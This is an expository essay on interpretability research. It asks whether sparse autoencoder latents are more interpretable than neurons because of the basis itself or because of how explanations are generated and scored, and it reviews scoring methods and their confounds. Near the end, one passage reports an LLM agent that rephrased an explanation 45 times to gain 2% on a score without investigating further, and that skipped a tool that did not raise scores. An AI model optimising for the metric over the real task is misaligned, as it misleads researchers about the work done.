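# Is interpretability a property of the basis or of the explanation procedure?

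## The question and the terms it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes by splitting it into parts that can be understood one at a time. The obvious part is the neuron, a single number that the network computes in one of its layers for each token (a word or piece of a word). But neurons in language models are often hard to interpret because they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to divide up a layer. A common one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that has a large stock of units, called latents, and represents the layer's activity using only a few of them at a time.

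SAEs became popular because of the claim that their latents are more interpretable than neurons. Bricken and colleagues argued for this claim in a small language model. In the same year, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, expressed it as a difference in scores, as most later work does. To produce the scores, one language model writes a short explanation of each unit, and a model then uses the explanation to predict where the unit fires on other text. Better predictions earn a higher score. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) still says that standard evaluations find SAE latents more interpretable than neurons.

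### Four ways for the claim to be true

If the latents do score higher, the reason may lie in the network. Training may have given it internal directions that each represent one thing. These directions would not line up with individual neurons, but the SAE would recover them.

Interpretability may also come from the text. Bricken and colleagues point out that a layer's activations reflect both the statistics of the data and what the network does to the data. Language contains many concepts that appear rarely but are meaningful when they do. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) gives "serendipitous" as an example. An SAE could therefore find something interpretable even in a network that only passed such regularities along.

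Alternatively, the SAE's training may explain why its units are easier to interpret. That training favours units that are silent most of the time, and a unit that fires on only a few tokens may be easier to describe than a neuron that is active on half of all tokens, whichever direction the unit reads. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) test this by freezing parts of the dictionary (the set of directions an SAE learns) at random values and training the rest. If interpretability scores reflect what the dictionary has learned, the frozen version should score much worse.

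van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, list the corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the explanation, and the explanation's wording as choices behind an explanation's score. Comparisons between dictionaries make sense only if scores reflect stable properties of the units rather than these choices. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, raises the possibility that a scorer could do well without the explanation. If every test snippet has the unit's strongest token in the middle, picking the middle token predicts firing quite well. Chen therefore counts a score as evidence about an explanation only if it beats the best rule of this kind on the same items, and if replacing the explanation with a shuffled one removes the advantage.

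All four reasons can hold at once, to different degrees. But only the one about the network supports the conclusion people usually want to draw, that latents are the parts the network itself computes with.

### Directions, neurons and superposition

For a single token, a layer's activations are a list of n numbers, or equally a point x in an n-dimensional space called the activation space. Each neuron is one coordinate of that point. A direction is any vector d of length 1 in the space, and reading the layer along d means taking the dot product d · x, a weighted sum of the coordinates. Reading a single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

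A basis is a set of directions together with a rule that turns x into one number per direction, and each member of the set is a unit. In mathematics, a basis has exactly n independent directions, but interpretability researchers also use the word for overcomplete sets, which have more directions than the space has dimensions. The same directions can yield units with very different firing patterns, depending on whether the rule keeps every dot product, sets the negative ones to zero, or keeps only the k largest.

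A feature is, loosely, a property of the input that the network represents. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three more precise definitions: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They lean towards the last. If features were human-understandable by definition, nobody could discover that they are interpretable. It helps to use "latent" for the unit an SAE produces and "feature" for the property it is supposed to match.

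A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is polysemantic. The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap. In symbols, x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ, where x is the layer's activation vector, the f's are feature directions, the a's are the strengths of the features, and m is larger than n, the number of dimensions.

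For example, two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120° apart: (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). If one feature is present at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1 and reading along either of the others gives −½. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two false readings. If two features are present together at that strength, each reads ½ instead of 1, which is tolerable. If all three are present equally, they cancel and every reading is 0. The arrangement therefore works well only when features are sparse, meaning rarely present. The first coordinate is one neuron's activation, and it changes when any of the three features appears, so that neuron is polysemantic even though each feature has its own direction. Larger spaces can fit far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions can grow exponentially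 with n.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common contexts, A to D, each determine the next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly in that context and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training to predict text therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though the network has no cleaner direction to find. A low interpretability score for neurons thus leaves open whether a better basis exists.

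### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE starts from the superposition formula and tries to recover both the directions and the strengths from x alone. Its encoder computes the latents' activations,

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b),

and its decoder rebuilds the layer from them,

x̂ = Dz + c,

where E and D are matrices and b and c are vectors, all of them learned. The training loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

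The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks; a larger λ usually means fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the k most active latents on each token, as Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) do in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. There are usually many more latents than neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

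Each latent has two vectors, a row of E that governs when it fires and a column of D that it adds to the reconstruction. A score that tests only when a latent fires therefore evaluates only the encoder. The loss has no term for meaning or for what the rest of the network does with the activations, so readable latents, where they occur, are a by-product of accuracy and sparsity.

A transcoder keeps this form and changes the target. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, and successive components read from it and add to it. One kind of component is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, and multiplies by a second matrix. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*,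 train a wide, sparse network TC to predict the MLP's output from its input x, with the loss

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

An SAE reconstructs a network's activations from sparse features, whereas a transcoder uses sparse features to approximate the computation of an MLP. The two may also take their inputs from different places in the network, since researchers often train SAEs on an MLP's output, while a transcoder takes the MLP's input. Either difference could cause a gap in their scores.

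### When a basis is privileged

In some layers, there is no reason to expect neurons to be more interpretable than directions picked at random. For example, suppose a layer with two neurons and no nonlinearity computes h = W₁x and passes it to a next layer that computes W₂h. If R is a rotation by 45°, and we replace W₁ with RW₁ and W₂ with W₂R⁻¹, the output becomes W₂R⁻¹RW₁x, which equals W₂W₁x for every input. But if h₁ used to track plural nouns and h₂ the past tense, the new neurons track two mixtures of them, (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and (h₁ + h₂)/√2. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) conclude in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* that an individual neuron in a network like this could represent any arbitrary feature.

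The rotation no longer cancels if each neuron has a ReLU. For h = (1, 3), without the rotation, the ReLU changes nothing and the next layer receives (1, 3). With the rotation, the ReLU receives (−√2, 2√2) and outputs (0, 2√2), which becomes (2, 2) when the rotation is undone. We can still reorder the neurons or rescale each by a positive factor and undo the change after the ReLU, but we can't do this with arbitrary rotations. A basis that the architecture singles out in this way is called privileged.

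Elhage and colleagues argue that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee it. They treat such a basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable. It therefore matters which vectors "the neuron basis" refers to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, distinguish an MLP's activations, which sit between its two matrices just after the nonlinearity, from its outputs, which come after the second matrix and have no privileged basis by design. Earlier comparisons with learned features used the outputs as their baseline.

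The architecture doesn't give the residual stream a privileged basis, because the neighbouring weights can absorb a rotation. But *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that one emerges in practice and attributes this to Adam, a common training algorithm whose updates depend on the choice of axes.

Even a privileged axis may not mean anything to a person. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) distinguish an axis that recurs across independently trained systems from one that matches a recognisable property, such as sentiment or grammatical number. Rotation can test for both because it preserves every distance between points, so any loss of alignment must come from changing the axes. They also point out that a polysemantic neuron may still be more selective for certain information than a random mixture of neurons would be.

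### A score with two arguments

S(B, P) is the average interpretability score that an explanation procedure P gives to the units of a basis B. P includes choosing examples, writing an explanation and scoring it. Three of the four reasons involve B, because an SAE's directions depend on the network, the text and the training recipe. The fourth, the scoring, is part of P. The text also affects P, because the scorer needs passages to work on. The opening claim is then S(latents, P) > S(neurons, P), usually for a single P.

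*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) proposes a similar division for explanation methods in general, crediting performance separately to the feature extractor and to the explainability method. In the simplest case, S(B, P) would be a sum, f(B) + g(P), and the gap between two bases would be the same under every procedure. Whether S is even approximately additive depends on what interpretability is.

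On the basis view, interpretability belongs to B. Some units respond to one thing and others to a mix of unrelated things, and P measures this difference. On the procedure view, P produces interpretability, and the score reflects how well particular examples, prompts and test items suit a unit's surface statistics, such as how often it fires. Paulo and Belrose (2025) give a reason to take the procedure view seriously in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, where they argue that scoring through written explanations makes it hard to separate the effects of the procedure from the latents' own interpretability.

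On the relational view, interpretability is a relation between B, P and an audience. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) adopts a definition of this type, the "degree to which an observer can understand the causes of a prediction", and holds that whether an interpretation works depends partly on the observer and the observer's goal. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020) calls any universal measure ill-defined. Paulo and Belrose consider a latent interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell the passages that activate it from those that do not, even if nobody can put that meaning into a sentence. A scorer that relies only on verbal explanations could rate such a latent as uninterpretable.

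The views imply different results when P changes and B stays fixed. On the basis view, a harsher scorer may lower every score, but latents should still score higher than neurons. If the order flips, a defender of this view has to say that one of the procedures is a bad instrument, and should be able to say which before seeing the result. On the procedure view, the order should change even with choices that nobody considers informative, such as which examples the sampler happened to draw. On the relational view, the order should stay the same under those choices but change when the audience or its goal changes, for instance from predicting when a unit fires to predicting what happens when someone switches it off. A change of corpus is harder to classify. Van der Ben and colleagues observe that a latent may score differently on Wikipedia than on other text because it really is specific to one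 domain.

The other test replaces the trained network with one that has the same architecture but random weights. The researcher has to train a new SAE on the new activations, so B changes too. If latents are interpretable because of what the network learned, the score should fall sharply. But the basis view alone does not require this. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve or even amplify sparse structure in its input, and an SAE could then find latents that each respond to one word. Those latents would be interpretable but would reveal nothing about learned computation. On the procedure view, the score should stay about the same as long as the new units resemble the old ones in the properties the pipeline is sensitive to. On the relational view, the outcome depends on the researcher's goal. Both networks may be equally useful for learning which text makes a unit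 fire, but a researcher who wants to know what a unit contributes to good predictions will find nothing in the random one.

Equal scores would therefore show that a high score does not require a trained network. The trained network's latents could still have learned content. Separating the text's contribution to the scores from the scorer's would require a comparison that also removes the text's structure.

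## How explanations are written and scored

The standard explanation procedure for SAE latents comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), and its code is available as an open-source library called Delphi. The paper reports that latents score higher than neurons under this procedure. Choices made at each stage of the procedure can change the score of the same unit.

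### From ten million tokens to one sentence

One of the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues studied has 131,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. To find out when a single latent from layer 8 fires, the pipeline runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and records the latent's activation on every token.

The choice of text determines which latents can get a score. On average, 15% of the latents in a layer never fired in this sample, and 30% fired no more than 200 times. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. In a smaller SAE with 16,000 latents, about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on the original sample. A comparison that leaves out units that fire too rarely therefore drops a much larger share of the larger SAE.

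The pipeline then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the latent fires. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, receives them with the active tokens marked and their activations listed after each passage, and is prompted to describe the pattern briefly. Showing 40 passages instead of 10 raised the median score on fuzzing (a test defined below) from 0.73 to 0.76, and 60 passages brought no further gain. Because the passages are short, Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on longer stretches of text.

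For some latents, the explanation and its scores depend heavily on which 40 passages the explainer is given. The layer 8 latent activates most strongly in passages about buffers. Given these, the explainer wrote that the latent represents the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. That explanation scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, another of the tests. When the passages came from the whole range of activations, they also contained "buff", "buffs" and the television series *Buffy*, and the explainer mentioned those too. The new explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection.

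A latent from layer 32 shows the opposite effect. The passages that activate it most strongly are about food, often leftovers, and the explanation written from them scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. When the explainer was given passages from the whole activation range, it wrote a vague sentence about prepositions, articles and words of possession. That explanation scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely above the 0.51 that a randomly assigned explanation gets.

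Paulo and colleagues chose these two latents as illustrations, and the average effect is smaller. Over several hundred latents, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 with the strongest passages and 0.77 with passages from every level of activation. But the sampling rule changed the buffer latent's fuzzing score by 0.15, about as much as the median gap of 0.14 between latents and sparsified neurons in the same paper. Testing only on strong activations would hide the problem, because the narrow explanation is accurate for them.

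### Five scores for one explanation

The scorer gets the explanation and 200 test passages. The latent fires in 100 of them, ten from each decile of its activation distribution, and does not fire in the other 100, which the pipeline draws at random from the corpus. The test passages should be new to the explainer, but Chen found that the current version of Delphi had already shown the explainer 10 of each latent's 50 activating test passages.

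The oldest score is simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced for neurons in 2023. The scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations,

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²),

where aₜ is the true activation on token t, sₜ is the predicted one, ā and s̄ are their means, and the sums run over all tokens in all test passages. Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number leaves r unchanged, so the scorer only has to get the relative sizes right. But it does have to find the right token. Take an invented passage of four tokens with true activations (8, 0, 0, 0). Predicting (10, 0, 0, 0) gives r = 1. Predicting (0, 0, 0, 10) gives r = −⅓, even though the scorer was right that the latent fires somewhere in the passage.

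Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on a small set that mixes a unit's strongest passages with random ones. Identifying the strong passages in such a set raises the score a lot. Chen tested this on 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, for which GPT-4's published simulations have a mean correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. The published files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. A rule that predicts 1 on every token of those five passages and 0 elsewhere reached a mean correlation of 0.227 without using the explanation or the text. GPT-4 did not see this order, so it can't have used the rule, but a moderate simulation score may only mean that the scorer can tell strong passages from random ones, not that it can tell which token matters.

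Paulo and colleagues argue that for a sparse unit, what matters most is whether it fires at all. They therefore treat the explanation as a classifier. In detection, the scorer sees a whole passage c and answers yes or no. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) defines the score as an accuracy,

D = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(c) = y(c)],

where N is the number of passages, ŷ(c) is the scorer's answer, and y(c) is 1 if the unit fires on at least one token of c and 0 otherwise. The bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

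Because one active token is enough to make a passage count as activating, this test only works for units that fire rarely. If a unit fires on each token independently with a 1% chance, about 28% of 32-token passages are activating. If the chance is 50%, practically every passage is activating, which leaves almost no negatives to test on. A researcher has to impose a threshold or a sparsity rule on such a unit before scoring it. Paulo and colleagues gave their randomly initialised SAE baseline a top-k rule because their sampling procedure needs sparse activations.

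In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether they fit the explanation. In activating passages the marks are on tokens where the unit fires, and in negatives they are on tokens where it doesn't. Fuzzing resembles simulation, except that the scorer doesn't have to find the tokens where the unit fires. For a latent that fires on web addresses with query parameters, one explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer only had to see that the marks were on a link for fuzzing, but had to work out which parts of the link made the latent fire for simulation.

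The marks alone can also reveal the correct answer. Chen examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAE latents. The language models that scored these runs reached a mean balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on activating and on non-activating passages) of 0.838. Answering yes whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979, and a rule that uses only the number of marks scored 0.969. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the pipeline's code. If the marks in the non-activating passages were at random positions instead, the middle-token rule would score 0.880.

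This doesn't show that the scorers used these cues. In the few passages where the middle-token rule gives the wrong answer, the scorers mostly gave the right one. Whether they used the number of marks is an open question. Chen also ran a simulation test on 49 latents, with one scorer, on passages cut so that the strongest token could be anywhere. The mean score fell from 0.478 to 0.331, perhaps partly because the new passages were also longer and more often non-activating. The ranking of the latents stayed fairly similar (rank correlation 0.73). So the cues make the level of a score hard to interpret, but there is no evidence yet that they change which latents score higher than others.

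The last two scores don't require yes-or-no answers. Surprisal scoring uses a language model that only continues text, and measures how much an explanation e raises the log-probability of a passage x:

V(x) = log p(x | e) − log p(x | e₀),

where e₀ is the uninformative description "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise it more for activating passages than for others. Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the explanation and the passage into vectors, and takes the cosine of the angle between them. In both cases the final score is the AUROC, the probability that a random activating passage gets a higher value than a random non-activating one. Chance is 0.5, as in detection and fuzzing.

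The best way to choose passages for the explainer depends on which score is used. Choosing the strongest passages gave the lowest median score on fuzzing and detection, but the highest on embedding (0.70, against 0.68 for passages from every level).

Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 70B would cost about $590 for detection, $680 for fuzzing and $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Embedding scoring would cost about $50. All five scores concern when a latent fires, while a sixth in the same paper, intervention scoring, concerns how changing the latent affects the model's output.

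### Negatives that are too easy

Random non-activating passages are usually easy to reject, which can hide bad explanations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a latent fires only on "return" in financial text, as in "a return of 6%". The corpus has 10 million tokens, split into 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. The word appears in 2,000 passages, of which 400 are financial. The explainer is given 40 of those 400 and writes "the word return". This explanation is poor because the latent doesn't fire in four out of five passages that contain the word.

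Suppose the scorer applies explanations perfectly. Given the wrong explanation, "return", it classifies all 100 activating passages correctly because they all contain the word. Of the 312,100 passages that don't activate the latent, 1,600 (about 0.5%) also contain it. A random sample of 100 contains 0.5 such passages on average, and the scorer classifies the other 99.5 correctly. The wrong explanation scores 0.997 on average and the correct one, "return in financial text", scores 1, so a test on 200 passages can't reliably distinguish them.

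Near-miss negatives can separate the wrong explanation from the correct one. If the 100 non-activating passages all come from the 1,600 that use the word in another sense, such as "return to the office", the wrong explanation fits every one of them. Its score falls to 0.50, while the correct explanation still scores 1.

The same arithmetic shows which units gain most from random negatives. Suppose a unit fires in a share p of all passages, and its explanation is too broad by a factor of c. That is, it fits every passage in which the unit fires, plus (c − 1) times as many in which the unit is silent. With random negatives, the balanced accuracy is

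1 − (c − 1)p / (2(1 − p)).

In the example, c is 5 and p is 0.00128, so the score is 0.997. For a unit that fires in 10% of passages, an explanation that is too broad by the same factor scores only 0.78. If the latents in a comparison fire much less often than the neurons, they can score higher even when the explanations for both are equally bad.

Most of the latents that Paulo and colleagues study fire on less than 0.1% of the data. They note that random negatives can't show whether a latent fires on a token in general or only in a particular context.

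*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how the choice of negatives affects explanation scores, using SAEs trained on eight language models. For 100 randomly chosen latents per SAE, one language model wrote the explanations and another scored them. The negatives were either random passages where the latent doesn't fire or passages where it doesn't fire but a latent with a similar decoder direction does. The second, harder kind lowered the mean AUROC for all eight SAEs, from 0.833 to 0.675 for Gemma 2 9B and from 0.753 to 0.677 for GPT-2. Random negatives make the Gemma latents look clearly more interpretable than the GPT-2 latents, and harder negatives remove the difference. This also happens when the explainer and the scorer swap roles. The explanations still beat chance, so they aren't as bad as the explanation "the word return", but a comparison between two dictionaries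 can evidently depend on the negatives.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) also argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automatic explanations tend to be too broad. They find that negative sentences refute explanations more effectively when they resemble the activating sentences.

A stricter test would require an explanation to distinguish a latent from all similar latents. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) measures how often labels do this. Of 722 latents with labels written by human experts, 82.1% share their label with at least one other latent, and 101 have the label "plural nouns". Detection scores don't reflect this, because two latents that fire in the same passages and have the same label get the same score, no matter how many other latents the label also fits.

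McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a latent with its neighbours, the latents that fire in the most similar sets of passages. For each neighbour, the scorer is given a passage where only the latent fires and a passage where only the neighbour fires. The score is the share of pairs in which the scorer rates the latent as more likely to fire in its own passage than in the neighbour's. A label that fits both equally well scores about 0.5.

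McCann did not run this test, however, and a shared label may be accurate. The "plural nouns" latents come from 18 layers across two models, and a model may well represent plurals in many layers. The label can be good enough to predict when a latent fires but useless for picking out a particular one.

### When a latent misses passages it should fire on

When a passage fits the explanation but the latent doesn't fire, the procedure may be at fault for writing too broad an explanation, as with "return". The basis may also be at fault, if the latent misses passages that mean the same as the ones it fires on. Detection can't distinguish these faults, and random negatives rarely include passages that would reveal either.

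In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) test whether a latent misses passages similar to those in which it fires, without using an explanation. They give a language model 15 passages in which the latent fires and ask for ten new passages like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages in which it fires. To check that the new passages were similar, they had people compare them with the originals without telling them where each came from. People rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating passages.

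In an SAE with a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity was only weakly related to the usual interpretability score (a correlation of 0.24). Of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 on interpretability, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer. The share in the whole dictionary could be different, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude about four fifths of the latents they sampled, which fired too rarely or stopped firing when the passages were shortened. Wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity.

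*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies one source of gaps. In SAEs that keep only the k most active latents, a latent can stop firing because others overtake it, even if its own score has hardly changed. Huang and colleagues paraphrased texts and measured how often a latent that fired on the original also fired on the paraphrase. For latents with a firing rate between 0.5% and 5%, this share fell from 0.645 at k = 32 to 0.497 at k = 128, averaged over three dictionary sizes. Dictionary size made little difference. Latents just above the cutoff dropped out in 94% of cases, compared with fewer than 1% for those furthest above it.

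Some of these latents may track a particular word, and those should not fire when a paraphrase removes it. Still, the effect of k is a problem for comparisons, because a larger k also improved reconstruction. A researcher who raises k for that reason may get less reliable latents. The activating half of a detection test won't show this, because it contains only passages in which the latent fired.

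### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for the same 800 explanations and compared the rankings using Spearman correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In a separate test, people rated 81 explanations on a four-point scale, where the lowest rating meant the explanation was unrelated to the text and the highest meant it accurately described the active tokens.

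| Score | Correlation with simulation | Correlation with detection | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Simulation | – | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.44 | – | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.32 |

Simulation and fuzzing test whether an explanation identifies the right tokens, while detection, surprisal and embedding test whether it identifies the right passages. An explanation can do one without the other. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on verbs such as "is" in certain formal sentences. The explanation described them as verbs that link a subject to additional information. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the scorer recognised the verbs when they were marked. But it scored 0.43 on detection, which is below chance, because such verbs are common and the explanation was too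 vague about the kind of sentence.

Simulation and detection scores have a correlation of 0.44, so they could differ substantially on which units are interpretable. If one basis has more units that track particular words and another has more that track topics, the choice of score could determine which basis looks more interpretable.

Fuzzing agrees best with the human ratings. But the ratings measure whether an explanation fits a given passage, and "the word return" would get the top rating wherever the latent fires. Agreement with these ratings is therefore weak evidence that a score can catch explanations that are too broad.

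### Careful explanations that score badly

In a 2026 study, Parkhamchuk and Payne manually checked Delphi's explanations for 50 latents of Gemma 2 2B and judged 19 of them inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input text when the latent was easier to understand by its effect on the model's output. Three were unclear or too long, and two were factually wrong.

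They then built a language model agent with tools for investigating a latent. It could look at weak activations, write sentences to test a hypothesis, amplify the latent while the model generated text, and revise its explanation. For 27 latents, they compared its explanations with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could run similar tests on Neuronpedia.

| Explanations written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
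|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |

The experts had tried to cover edge cases, state the limits of each pattern and mention effects on the output. For one latent, Delphi's explanation was the phrase "so far", which scored 97.5% on detection. The expert wrote that the latent fires on "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and on "to" in "to date", and this explanation scored 59%.

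Parkhamchuk and Payne see weak evidence here that the scores have a ceiling, and they suspect that the latents cause it. Many latents may have no meaning that fits in one sentence, in which case no explanation can score well. Some of their data supports this. When they grouped the latents by how much of their activation falls on a single token, the best of the three explanations averaged 91.6% for latents where that share was at least half and 76.7% for latents where it was below a tenth. Each of these groups has only five latents, though.

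But the latents can't explain why the experts did worse than Delphi, since everyone worked on the same ones. The phrase that scored 97.5% on the "so far" latent also appears in the expert's longer explanation, so a scorer that applied that explanation correctly should have accepted nearly all the same passages. The experts also came close to the automated methods on embedding scores, which don't require a model to apply a rule. So the scorer itself also seems to limit scores, at least for explanations with several conditions.

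This fits with the earlier results of Paulo and colleagues. For 100 latents, human explanations scored about as well as Llama 70B's on fuzzing (medians of 0.75 and 0.76) and detection (medians of 0.74 for both), and better on simulation (0.36 against 0.29). The experts in the later study probably did worse because of the kind of explanation they wrote, not because they were human.

A stronger scorer might help, but the evidence is mixed. In tests by Paulo and colleagues, replacing Llama 8B with Llama 70B as the scorer raised the median fuzzing score from 0.70 to 0.76. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no better than Llama 70B on fuzzing, but raised the simulation score from 0.29 to 0.33. But most of these explanations were short. Parkhamchuk and Payne used Claude Haiku 4.5 both to write the automated explanations and to score all the explanations, including the experts'. Rescoring the experts' explanations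 with a stronger model would show how much the scorer contributes to their lower scores. Paulo and Belrose avoid the issue by using scores that need no written explanation.

The scores also influenced what the agent did. It rarely used its tool for testing effects on the output, which did not improve detection or fuzzing scores. On one latent, it rephrased its explanation 45 times to gain 2% without investigating further. A simple script that tried several styles of explanation and kept the one with the highest score beat both the agent and Delphi. Selecting explanations this way requires giving every unit the same number of attempts. Otherwise, the basis that gets more attempts will look more interpretable.

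## Neurons compared with random directions

A decade before SAEs became popular, researchers were already comparing bases by asking whether a neuron is easier to interpret than a random direction in the same layer. A random direction is a good baseline because it can be measured using the same activations on the same data, but nothing in training gave it a meaning of its own. If people find random directions as interpretable as neurons, then what they are noticing is not specific to neurons.

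### Why almost any direction can look meaningful

In 2013, researchers often interpreted a neuron in an image network by looking at the images that activate it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) did the same for random directions in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Let φ(x) be a layer's activation vector for an image x, let I be a set of images that the network did not see in training, and let eᵢ be the vector with 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The top image for neuron i is

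x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩ over all x in I,

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The top image for a random direction v is

x′ = argmax ⟨φ(x), v⟩ over all x in I.

Szegedy and colleagues displayed the highest-ranking images for several neurons and several random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the images for one neuron shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, the images for both neurons and random directions also seemed meaningful. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space of activations as a whole contains the meaning, and that individual neurons have no special role in it.

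These were judgements by eye on a few rows of images. The paper doesn't report how many directions looked meaningful or show rows of randomly chosen images for comparison. Some captions also join two properties with "or", such as an upper round stroke or a lower straight one. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of analysis leaves the rest of a unit's behaviour unexplained.

An invented example shows how much we can miss by looking only at the top images. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and we have 1,000 images each of cats, cars, trees and faces. Each neuron responds to a different kind of image, and its activation averages 10 for that kind and 0 for the others. Individual images vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.5 in every direction. These neurons are about as interpretable as neurons can be.

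Along the direction v = (0.7, 0.5, −0.5, −0.1), the average reading is 7 for cats, 5 for cars, −5 for trees and −1 for faces. The ten highest cat readings are all above about 10.5, a level that only one car in 8,000 reaches. So the top ten images for v are usually all cats, just as they are for the cat neuron, and someone who looks only at those ten images can't tell v from the neuron. Another random direction might have its largest weight on the tree neuron and look like a tree detector. The top ten images include more than one category only when the two largest average readings are close.

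The difference shows up further down the ranking. The 1,000 images that activate the cat neuron most are almost exactly the 1,000 cats, while the 1,000 images with the highest values along v are about 748 cats and 252 cars.

### Rotating a layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) ran a test that looks further down the ranking in *Network Dissection*. They used a collection of images called Broden, which has labels for about 1,200 visual concepts, including objects, materials, textures and colours. Most of these labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. For each unit k, they set a threshold that the unit exceeds at 0.5% of all image locations. They then compared Mₖ(x), the region of image x where the unit is above its threshold, with L_c(x), the region labelled with concept c:

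IoU = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|.

The sums include all images with labels of the relevant kind. This ratio, called intersection over union, is 1 if the unit marks exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if it marks none of them. In the example above, marking the top 1,000 images gives the cat neuron a ratio of about 1 and v a ratio of 748/1,252, or 0.60.

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a concept detector if its best ratio was above 0.04. This is a low threshold, since if the unit and the concept each cover 1,000 pixels, an overlap of 77 pixels is enough. They scored a layer by its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that at least one unit detects.

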